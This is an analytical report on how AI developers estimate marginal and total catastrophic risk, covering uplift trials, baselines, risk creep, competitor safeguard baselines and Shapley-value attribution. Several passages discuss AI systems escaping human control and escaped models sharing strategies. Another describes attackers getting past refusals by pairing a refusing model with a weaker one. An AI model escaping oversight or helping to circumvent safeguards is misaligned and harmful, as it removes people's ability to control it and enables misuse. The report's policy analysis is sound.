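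One of their tasks shows that AI's measured benefit depends on what the control group has. The researchers gave both groups the key published paper for a long virology problem, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage on such problems comes partly from finding the right literature, although missing instructions and refusals by the models also affected this result.

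One explanation for why AI helped so much more on a computer than in the laboratory is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which text conveys badly. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Repeating the trial with newer models could therefore show more uplift than the 2025 results suggest, so a developer should not cite those results as evidence about its current models.

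Safeguards also affect the result. Hong and colleagues removed the safety filters, so their trial concerns the risk before safeguards. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, by contrast, 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. To estimate residual risk, a developer would need to run the trial with the safeguards it plans to use.

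### From uplift to a probability

An uplift trial measures how much AI improves volunteers' performance on one task. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from that result takes several more steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for those steps, developed mainly for cyberattacks.

Researchers start with a scenario that specifies the kind of attacker, target and method. They break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. To set the baseline, they estimate all of these for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review.

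Experts then estimate the main quantities again, assuming the attackers have a model that can solve test problems up to a stated difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess with a low and a high value, discusses it with the others and may revise it. A computer simulation draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a range for the total. Subtracting the baseline total gives the marginal risk.

The following example uses invented numbers for an attack that blacks out a region. It gives single figures where Murray and colleagues would use ranges, and it treats attempts as independent.

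| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of then causing a blackout | 20% | 20% |
| Damage from a successful attack | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Chance of at least one success in a year** | 2.0% | 16.5% |
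| **Expected damage in a year** | $20 million | $270 million |

The marginal risk is 14.5 percentage points a year, or $250 million in expected damage. An uplift trial covering the whole attack would show only that AI triples the success rate. Tripling the success rate of the original 20 attempts would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack to 5.8%, an increase of less than 4 points. Most of the marginal risk appears only when the estimate includes the 40 extra attempts, and a trial with volunteers cannot measure how many more people would try.

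Uplift can also overstate the change in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial and associated a finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This may be because success in the laboratory is only part of what an attacker needs. Hong and colleagues' participants, for example, did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

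The baseline is easier to estimate for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because cyberattacks happen constantly and analysts have records of them. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but this leaves a wide range of possible values below it. To test the baseline step, they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in the field with the best data.

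Two simplifications in the method probably make its estimates too low. It does not account for a higher chance of success attracting more attackers, and it captures extreme losses poorly. It also covers only some scenarios, so the results do not add up to a total for all cyberattacks, let alone all catastrophes.

### Why the baseline becomes harder to observe

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials. They distinguish a control, the comparison group within one study, from a baseline, the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A control group with ordinary internet access was a fair stand-in for a world without AI in 2023, but it is a much worse one now.

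The simplest problem is that people in the control group may cheat by using AI. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug on their own, whereas almost anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls such cheating "contamination" and warns that it shrinks the measured effect. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 25%, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's success rate will be 13%. The trial will show an uplift of 12 percentage points instead of 15.

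Researchers can limit AI use among participants who are meant to work without it. Hong and colleagues gave participants special laptops and blocked chatbots on the network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to using some AI anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere.

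A second problem is that the internet now contains AI. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, and Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search setting that hides them. Neither measure removes web pages that people wrote with AI. The control groups therefore had a version of the internet that few people still use and that also differed slightly from the internet of 2023.

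The volunteers have changed as well. Someone who has relied on chatbots for three years may search the web less skilfully than a similar person did in 2023, which would exaggerate the measured uplift. They may also remember things a chatbot taught them, which would reduce it. Taking the chatbot away during a trial does not undo either effect.

The meaning of "a world without AI" also becomes less clear as time passes. It could mean the world as it was in 2023, or the present world as it would be if nobody had developed modern AI. Suppose that 1% of serious attacks of some kind succeeded in 2023, that better conventional tools alone would have raised this to 2% by 2030, and that the actual figure in 2030, with AI, is 5%. The marginal risk per attack is 4 percentage points against the first baseline and 3 against the second. Analysts have records of the first baseline, but using it attributes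 to AI the percentage point that conventional tools would have added anyway. The second isolates the effect of AI, but nobody can observe it, so analysts would have to imagine both the tools attackers would have had and the defences companies and governments would have built without AI.

Some developers have begun to use another AI model as the control. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing its Beam model with Kimi K3 as a source of help for novices. This kind of control better reflects what attackers already have, but the trial cannot show how far AI as a whole has raised the risk. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem, in which a large change in capability can pass unnoticed because the reference point keeps moving. This is a good reason to keep estimating the no-AI baseline, even roughly.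 Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also recommend that every study state which older tools its control group has, so that readers can see when the reference point moves.

### Loss of control

The risk that AI systems escape human control does not exist without AI, so a better control group would not help measure it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in passing that such scenarios have no "baseline". The marginal risk therefore equals the absolute risk, as it does for any wholly new danger. It cannot be expressed as a ratio, because that would require dividing by zero.

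Absolute and marginal risk are equal only if the estimate covers catastrophes from loss of control over AI alone. If the harm were a million deaths from any cause, the baseline would include wars and natural pandemics, and the two measures would differ.

Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for intentional misuse and set AI takeover aside in a footnote as speculative. If a developer applies the framework to all its risks, their relative importance depends on whether it measures absolute or added risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.5% without AI and 0.8% with it, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic loss of control of AI is 0.2%. The biological risk is four times as large in absolute terms, but only one and a half times as large when measured against a world without AI (0.3 percentage points against 0.2), because some of the biological risk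 would exist without AI and none of the loss-of-control risk would.

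## Measuring added risk against models already released

Instead of imagining a world without AI, a developer can compare its new model with the models people already have. Chen and Alaga call this the "post-AI" baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), and it includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The developer therefore has to find the most dangerous model on the market, whoever made it, and estimate how much risk its own model would add.

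Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. If the developer in the invented case switched from a no-AI baseline to an existing-models baseline between two reports, its published figure would fall from 0.7 to 0.1 percentage points even if nothing else had changed.

They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that drive the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort. Preparing to reduce the aggregate risk is much harder, because no single developer controls it, and a developer that tracks only the risk it adds would not know when the total had become unacceptable.

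### What a release decision can change

The best argument for the existing-models baseline is that a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot undo earlier releases. If the developer in the invented case withholds its model, the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at 1.1% rather than falling to the 0.5% of a world without AI. The decision changes the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a report that gave only the 0.7 figure would make it look seven times as consequential as it is. The argument is especially strong when the earlier models have open weights, since nobody can recall those.

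OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with other companies' open models on OpenAI's biology evaluations. On most of the evaluations, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. OpenAI concluded that releasing the gpt-oss models was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, and its safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" capability level for biological, chemical or cyber risk. This test measures the model's capability regardless of what rivals have released. It is a useful complement to the comparison because a model can be slightly more capable than its rivals even when they score "at or near" the same level. A long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last,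 could therefore pass the comparison every time.

### Risk creep

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% without AI, and developers then make ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points.

| Release | Total before | Total after | Added to existing models | Added to a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2nd | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
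| 5th | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 10th | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

Every developer that uses the existing-models baseline correctly reports 0.1 points of added risk, yet the total has tripled. This gradual accumulation is called risk creep. Because the tenth report gives the same figure as the first, a reader who saw only the tenth could not tell how much the total had grown.

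Ratios make the trend look even better. The first release raises the risk by 20% and the tenth by only about 7%, so developers that reported percentage increases would seem to be getting safer. A limit expressed as a ratio would also become looser over time. If a rule allowed each release to raise the risk by up to 20%, the tenth could add about 0.52 percentage points and bring the total risk to 3.1%.

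The reported figure also depends on how often developers release. Twenty releases that add 0.05 percentage points each would raise the total from 0.5% to 1.5%, and so would a hundred that add 0.01 each. If a company refuses to release anything that adds more than 0.05 points, it would block a model that adds 0.1 but allow the same improvement as five updates that add 0.02 each. The company may have ordinary commercial reasons to release improvements in small steps, even if it doesn't intend to get around the limit.

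Small increases from one model to the next are also harder to detect. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success, so a trial of that size comparing a model with its predecessor would usually find no significant difference. Even if ten such trials in a row found none, the total increase could be large, and a comparison of the first model with the last would be far more likely to detect it.

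The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, warns of "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Risk creep is the growth in risk when many models each add too little to cross a threshold. The Forum adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

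As an alternative, the Forum considers a static standard, which developers would set at one date, such as 2023, and never adjust. It says developers that kept to the standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and might be unable to sustain it unless the whole industry or an international body adopted it. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Measuring risk from a fixed baseline doesn't have the competitive drawback of setting a fixed limit on risk. A company can publish how far the risk has risen since 2023 without promising to stop at any particular level, and doing so would not slow its next release. One extra column in the table above would show the gradual rise. The harder problem, described in the previous section, is that the 2023 baseline becomes more difficult to estimate each year.

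The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice of baseline open and calls for common practice across the industry. One option it mentions is for developers to commit to safety standards as stringent as the current level in the ecosystem, and to share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would discourage any one company from falling below its peers, but if the "current" level moves with the industry, standards could still decline across all companies. Even if safeguards stayed constant, risk might grow as models become more capable. Ten months later, Ziosi and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that is comparable across companies and accounts for accumulation.

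### Whether matching a rival's weaker safeguards changes the total

Developers can use the existing-models baseline to set safeguards as well as to decide whether to release a model. Several companies' safety frameworks use it as a competitor baseline, allowing them to lower their safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that an attacker whom one model refuses will use the other, so the stricter safeguards cost money without making anyone safer.

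Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally sensible to measure, but they doubt this application of it. A company would have to establish three things before claiming that lowering its safeguards leaves total risk unchanged.

The company would first need to know that the rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold. Developers find this difficult to determine even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, the company may have to rely on press releases and model cards, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate performance.

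The company would then need to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards.

The last step is to show that weaker safeguards on the company's own model would not meaningfully increase total risk, which requires defining "meaningfully". If a company judged each of the three steps correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about 51% of the time (0.8³).

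A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards may wrongly weaken its own. The opposite mistakes leave it with stricter safeguards than it needs, which is expensive but not dangerous. Competitive pressure makes the dangerous mistakes more tempting, and Williams and colleagues warn that it could reinforce the biases companies already have.

### When attackers can switch models

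Suppose the company gets the first two steps right. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify conditions under which the total would stay the same, but they doubt that any of them reliably holds.

| Condition | Why it may fail | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's riskier model | its dangerous capabilities may not be public knowledge | questionable |
| Attackers can switch to it easily | it may need more computing power or technical skill | questionable |
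| Using both models gives no extra help | the models may have complementary strengths | unlikely to hold |

An invented example shows how much the first two conditions matter. A hundred people a year want to use AI for some kind of attack, and all of them can use the company's well-known model. Each has a 2% chance of success with a weakly protected model and a 0.5% chance with a strongly protected one. Only 40 know about the rival's weakly protected model and can run it.

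If the company keeps its safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is 1.1 a year (40 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.005). If it weakens them to match the rival's, the number rises to 2.0, because the other 60 people then have a weakly protected model too. The number would be 2.0 in both cases only if all 100 could already use the rival's model. So the claim that nothing changes depends on how many attackers would switch to the rival's model, and a developer may have very little evidence about that.

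The companies' argument is strongest for skilled and well-informed attackers. A state-backed group probably knows which models have weak safeguards and can run them. One company's safeguards may do little to stop such a group while still stopping many less capable people. To make the argument honestly, a company would therefore have to make it for each kind of attacker rather than for misuse in general.

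### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about switching does not work for accidents, because no attacker is looking for the weakest model. Suppose a company and its rival each have ten million users. With weak safeguards, a model seriously harms five users in every million, for example through bad medical advice, and with strong safeguards it harms one in every million. If only the rival has weak safeguards, 60 people are harmed (50 + 10). If the company weakens its safeguards too, the number rises to 100. The company's strong safeguards protect 40 of its users whether the rival's safeguards are strong or weak.

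Williams and colleagues cite harmful health advice and assistance with suicide as examples of harms that grow with the number of people exposed. They think structural risks, which arise from how AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow with each additional deployment.

They consider the argument weaker still for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could roughly double the probability. An attacker who already has one model may not need another, but a second model can escape whether or not the first does. Escaped models might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, though this is speculative. Even without such interactions, deploying a second system with weak controls creates another opportunity for something to go wrong.

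A competitor baseline could therefore be reasonable only for a narrow class of misuse in which attackers are well informed and the models are close substitutes. A company that applied it to all severe risks would be using an argument about attackers to justify weaker protection against accidents.

### How standards can erode

Williams and colleagues think standards could erode even if companies made all these assessments perfectly. They describe two ways this could happen, one sudden and one gradual.

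In a "race to the bottom", the least responsible developer lowers its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, one company lowering its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. They also acknowledge the Forum's concern that companies with fixed limits could lose ground to less careful rivals, and suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate.

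Suppose attackers can switch freely between models and always use the one with the weakest safeguards. One of five developers lowers its safeguards, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. The other four then lower theirs, and each can correctly report that it has added no risk, so the race to the bottom may seem to do no extra harm.

But the risk is now harder to reduce. When only one developer had weak safeguards, a regulator could have brought the risk back to 0.2% by dealing with that company alone. After the others follow, all five have to restore their safeguards, and the first to do so doesn't lower the risk by itself. The competitor baseline doesn't capture this because it measures the risk immediately after each decision, not how easily anyone could reduce it later.

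Williams and colleagues call the gradual process a "boiling frog" dynamic. It is risk creep in which companies each relax their safeguards slightly instead of releasing more capable models. It may also provoke less resistance, since they expect a public backlash to be slower if risk rises gradually than if standards collapse all at once. They consider both processes plausible, particularly if no regulator or other body monitors the total risk.

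Both processes also weaken the best argument for the existing-models baseline. Once a company releases a model or relaxes a safeguard, its decision becomes part of the baseline for its rivals. If a release adds 0.1 points and leads two rivals to make changes that add 0.1 points each, it has raised total risk by 0.3 points. A developer that reports 0.1 omits the risk its decision led rivals to add, which is part of the decision's effect even though it is difficult to estimate.

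### Limiting the comparison for open models

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer. They keep the comparison with existing models but limit what a developer can conclude from it. They accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also note that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

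Under their framework, the amount of scrutiny depends on how a model compares with the best closed models.

| Capability of the open model | Scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| Level with it | standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry |

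This arrangement directs effort to the releases most likely to change what people can do. However, the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would need an outside audit today might need only a simplified evaluation in two years, with the same capabilities. Closed models also have filters and monitoring, so an equally capable open model can still give attackers something they could not get before. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss-120b with other open models largely avoids this second problem.

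Tse and colleagues add several limits that partly compensate. They want developers to test what a well-resourced actor could do by fine-tuning the weights, instead of testing only the model as released. They also recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses fixed "red lines" for dangers such as biological or cyber attacks, pending a new evaluation. A developer could not then justify a release just by pointing out that an equally dangerous model already exists.

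A comparison made at the time of release does not establish how much harm may follow. The largest open models require substantial computing power and expertise, which may initially keep less capable attackers from using them. But a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version, so switching to an open model may become easier after the developer has finished its assessment. Developers should therefore repeat the relevant tests when a model's training, ability to use tools or release method changes materially.

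Following the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a substantial total, even when each release looks acceptable. They recommend periodically reviewing whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release. In the ten-release example, a review after the fifth release would show a total increase of 0.5 points, while each individual report had shown an increase of 0.1.

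The timing of such reviews matters especially for open models. Suppose the first five of the ten releases were closed and the last five open. If a review then found that 1.5% was too high, developers could withdraw the closed models and bring the total down to 1.0%, but they could not remove the 0.5 percentage points added by the open ones. They could therefore no longer meet a limit of 0.8%, even if the review found that to be the acceptable level.

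Staged release gives developers more time to discover that risk has accumulated across releases. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before wider access began, and how the full weights were published only after the safety evaluations were complete. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also recommends staged releases, arguing that a safe release depends on both the model and the ecosystem it enters. Staging helps with accumulation only if reviewers use the extra time to examine the total risk as well as the latest addition. For open models, the preparation that Chen and Alaga recommend has to begin before the total reaches its limit, because developers cannot lower it afterwards by withdrawing the models.

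## Why developers' marginal risks do not add up to the total

A regulator that collects a correct marginal risk figure from every developer cannot, in general, add the figures up to get the risk from the whole industry. The sum can be far above the total or far below it, even zero. The figures add up in the invented case used so far only because that case assumed they would, for simplicity.

Marginal risk here means withdrawal marginal risk, which is how much the total risk would fall if one developer removed its models and all the others stayed. This is the "marginal" risk that Anthropic rated in February 2026.

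### Independent risks

Suppose that three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period, and that the chances are independent, so an outcome at one company has no bearing on the others. The world avoids a catastrophe only if all three companies do, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. The total risk is therefore 27.1%. In general, if developer i has probability pᵢ, then

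total = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the developers.

If developer i withdraws, its term drops out of the product. Subtracting the new total from the old one gives

withdrawal marginal risk of developer i = pᵢ × Π(1 − pⱼ), multiplied over every other developer j

This is the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe and no other developer does. For each of the three developers it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 percentage points, and the three figures sum to 24.3. The missing 2.8 points are the probability that two or three developers would each cause a catastrophe. Withdrawing one developer would not prevent a catastrophe in those cases, so no developer's figure includes them.

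| Each developer's chance | Total | Each withdrawal marginal risk | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 24.3 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

When the risks are small and independent, the sum of the developers' marginal risks is close to the total. When each of the three developers has a 50% chance, the sum is less than half of the total. Each developer's marginal risk peaks at about 14.8 points, when each has a one-in-three chance, then falls as the industry becomes more dangerous, to below 1 point when each has a 90% chance. A developer's marginal risk can also fall without any effort on its part. If its own chance stays at 10% while its two rivals go from 10% to 50%, its withdrawal marginal risk drops from 8.1 points to 2.5.

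An online post criticising marginal risk suggested that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk would naively be a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with an example in which the fraction is much smaller. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. A safe system would stop dangerous ones from emerging later, so the outcome depends on whichever developer builds such a system first. The chance that at least one of them builds one is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and the chance of extinction is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third developer's marginal risk is 2.88 percentage points.

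The third developer therefore adds 2.88 points, about a tenth of its share if the total were split equally. The first developer accounts for most of the total, since it would bring a 72% chance of extinction on its own. Each of the three could truthfully say that withdrawing alone would lower the risk by less than 3 points, although the risk would fall by more than 89 points if they all withdrew. The commenter agreed that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination and the greater chance that someone defects when there are more parties.

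### Correlated risks

Independence is a strong assumption. *Dividing the expected payoff resulting from joint actions* (Dehez, 2023) uses the same formula for the total and calls independence "clearly a limitation". AI developers use similar technology, so a flaw in one company's system may also exist in the others. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that models tend to fail together.

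In the extreme case, the 10% risk at each of the three developers comes entirely from uncertainty about whether a training method they share produces systems that turn against people. Either all three cause a catastrophe or none does. The total risk is then 10% instead of 27.1%, and each developer's withdrawal marginal risk is zero, because if one withdrew, the other two would still cause the catastrophe.

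Partly correlated risks give results in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that all three developers share, and each also has a separate 5% chance of making a mistake. Each developer's risk is then just under 10%, and the total is 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). Each developer's withdrawal marginal risk is 4.3 percentage points, and the three sum to 12.9 points, about 70% of the total, compared with 90% when the risks were independent. The sum would equal the total only if the three risks never coincided, in which case the total would be about 30%.

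A shared flaw also changes which precautions are worth taking. If the developers' risks are perfectly correlated, no developer can reduce the total risk by withdrawing alone, but one safety discovery that all three adopt could remove the whole 10%.

### Substitutes and complements

A model's marginal risk also depends on which other models attackers could use instead. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening without AI and a 5% chance if attackers can use any one of three developers' models, so AI adds 4 percentage points. Because the models are substitutes, the chance stays at 5% if one developer withdraws. Each developer's withdrawal marginal risk is therefore zero, and so is the sum. The chance would return to 1% only if all three withdrew.

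Now suppose that two models have different strengths and that neither helps an attacker without the other, which makes them complements. The chance of an attack is 5% with both models and 1% with one or none. Withdrawing either model lowers the chance by 4 percentage points, so adding the two marginal risks gives 8 points, which overstates the 4 points that AI adds. Prevention is easier than with substitutes, because either developer can remove all of the added risk by itself.

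Jones and colleagues found that AI models can complement each other in several kinds of misuse, including writing manipulative social media posts and deliberately insecure software. They paired capable models, which refused harmful requests, with weaker ones, which often did not. The pairs generally succeeded much more often than either model alone. In the most striking case, a pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. An AI model wrote the test problems for that task and another graded the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

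The capable models did not have to produce anything harmful themselves, so a developer testing such a model alone could correctly find that it behaves well and still miss much of the risk it adds. Success rates also tended to rise as either model in the pair improved. A developer's marginal risk can therefore grow after release if another company publishes a better model to pair with the developer's. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with others for as long as it is in use.

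Marginal risks can add up to the total even when the models are not independent. The epidemiologists Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, describe two people and two hazards. The first person falls ill from either hazard, and the second only from both together. Each hazard alone would make one person ill, and the two together make two people ill, so the effects appear to add. The same can happen with two AI models that are substitutes for one kind of attack and complements for another. If AI adds 4 points to the risk of each attack, withdrawing either model alone removes nothing from the first risk and 4 points from the second. The two withdrawal figures sum to 8 points, which is the total that AI adds across both attacks.

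### Percentages above 100 in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face the double counting of complements whenever they calculate an attributable fraction, the share of disease cases that would not have occurred without a particular cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer.

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
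|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink have 12 cases per 100,000 people per year. If they had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had not drunk alcohol, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two fractions sum to 142% because some cases require both causes, and the calculation counts those cases under each. Rothman and Greenland point out that, with more causes, the sum has no upper limit.

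The risks attributed to separate causes of a disease can also add up to more than the total. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes a 1979 study of American insulation workers in which asbestos exposure multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 5, smoking by about 11, and the two together by 53. By these figures, about 90% of the risk among workers with both exposures is attributable to smoking and about 80% to asbestos.

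Rothman and Greenland also describe a dispute in which scientists wrongly expected such fractions to sum to 100%. In the 1970s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancers. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. The estimate may have been too high, but this argument was invalid because one case of cancer can have several causes. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it reasoned that, because its rivals account for 90% of the industry's risk, it can account for no more than 10%.

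The overlap is useful for prevention. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths* explains that there can be several ways to prevent the same death. A regulator that cannot persuade one developer to act may be able to prevent the same catastrophe through another, if their models are complements.

### When courts give up the but-for test

Lawyers are more familiar with the problem of substitutes. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that the but-for test of causation is equivalent to checking whether the defendant's withdrawal marginal contribution is zero. In a standard example, two careless campers start separate fires that merge and destroy a lodge. Either fire would have been enough, so under the test neither camper caused the loss.

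Under the but-for test, none of the three substitute models would count as a cause either, since the attack would have been just as likely without any one of them. This is a problem for Koessler and colleagues, who treat the test as the minimum condition for saying that a model caused a harm. If they applied it to one model at a time, they would attribute none of the 4 points to anyone.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Each mining company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold every company liable, and Williams and colleagues warn AI companies that a similar argument about their rivals might not protect them.

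Under one replacement for the but-for test, a defendant's conduct counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of causes that was sufficient for the harm. Any two of the five mines form such a set, and each of the two is necessary to it, so all five mines count as causes. The test does not measure how much each mine contributed.

The leading British asbestos cases concern a slightly different problem. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos dust while working for several employers. One employer's dust might have caused the disease by itself, but medical science could not establish whose. The judges decided that such a worker could sue any of the employers, as the House of Lords later summarised in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). It was enough that the employer had materially increased the risk. The workers in *Fairchild* could not prove what had happened, whereas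 in the example of the five mines everyone knows exactly what happened and the but-for test still clears each company.

British law then tried two ways of sharing the cost, which the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) describes. *Barker* made each employer liable only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Because many former employers no longer existed, victims could recover only part of their losses. In the same year as *Barker*, Parliament made each responsible employer liable for the whole amount in mesothelioma cases. In *Sienkiewicz*, the Court of Appeal held an employer liable for causing a woman's disease although it had raised her risk by only 18%, from 24 cases per million to about 28.

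Dropping the but-for test does not make every contributor liable, though. The family of Timothy Bostic, who died of mesothelioma, sued Georgia-Pacific and 39 other companies. The Texas Supreme Court held that the family did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without Georgia-Pacific's product. They had to show that it was a substantial factor in his illness, and they lost because their evidence of causation was insufficient, according to Justia's summary of *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corp* (2014).

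These courts were deciding who should pay for harm that had already occurred, and the defendants had usually breached a duty. A risk estimate concerns harm that may never happen and does not assume that anyone is at fault. But like the court in *Barker*, a regulator that wants to divide a total among developers needs a rule under which the shares add up to that total.

### Adding risks in order of release

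One such rule is to measure each developer's addition when it enters the market. With three independent risks of 10%, the first developer adds 10 percentage points. The second raises the total from 10% to 19%, adding 9 points, and the third raises it to 27.1%, adding 8.1. These additions always sum to the total, whether the models are independent, correlated, substitutes or complements, because each measurement starts where the last one ended.

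A drawback of counting each release's added risk in order is that identical developers receive different figures. If the models are substitutes, the first release adds 4 points and the later ones add nothing. If they are complements, the first release adds nothing and the second adds 4. In both cases, one developer is assigned all of the risk, although the models are equally dangerous.

Withdrawal marginal risk is calculated as if every developer had arrived last. With independent risks, this gives all three developers the lowest figure, 8.1 points, so the sum falls short of the total. If every developer were counted as arriving first, each would get 10 points, and the sum of 30 would be too high.

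Measuring in order of release also requires someone to keep a running total. Suppose two substitute models come out on the same day, and both developers measure from the 1% baseline. Each correctly reports an addition of 4 points, so a reader who adds the two reports gets 8. Someone has to decide which release counts first, or treat the two as a single addition.

The record would also need new entries whenever a developer withdrew a model, relaxed its safeguards or discovered that an old model was dangerous in combination with a new one. Because the record depends on confidential information from every developer, a regulator or a shared industry body would have to keep it.

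### The Shapley value

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging each developer's marginal risk over all the orders in which the developers could have arrived. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Three developers can arrive in six orders, and each comes first in two, second in two and third in two. With independent risks of 10%, each developer's share is the average of 10, 9 and 8.1, which is 9.03 points. The three shares sum to the total risk of 27.1%.

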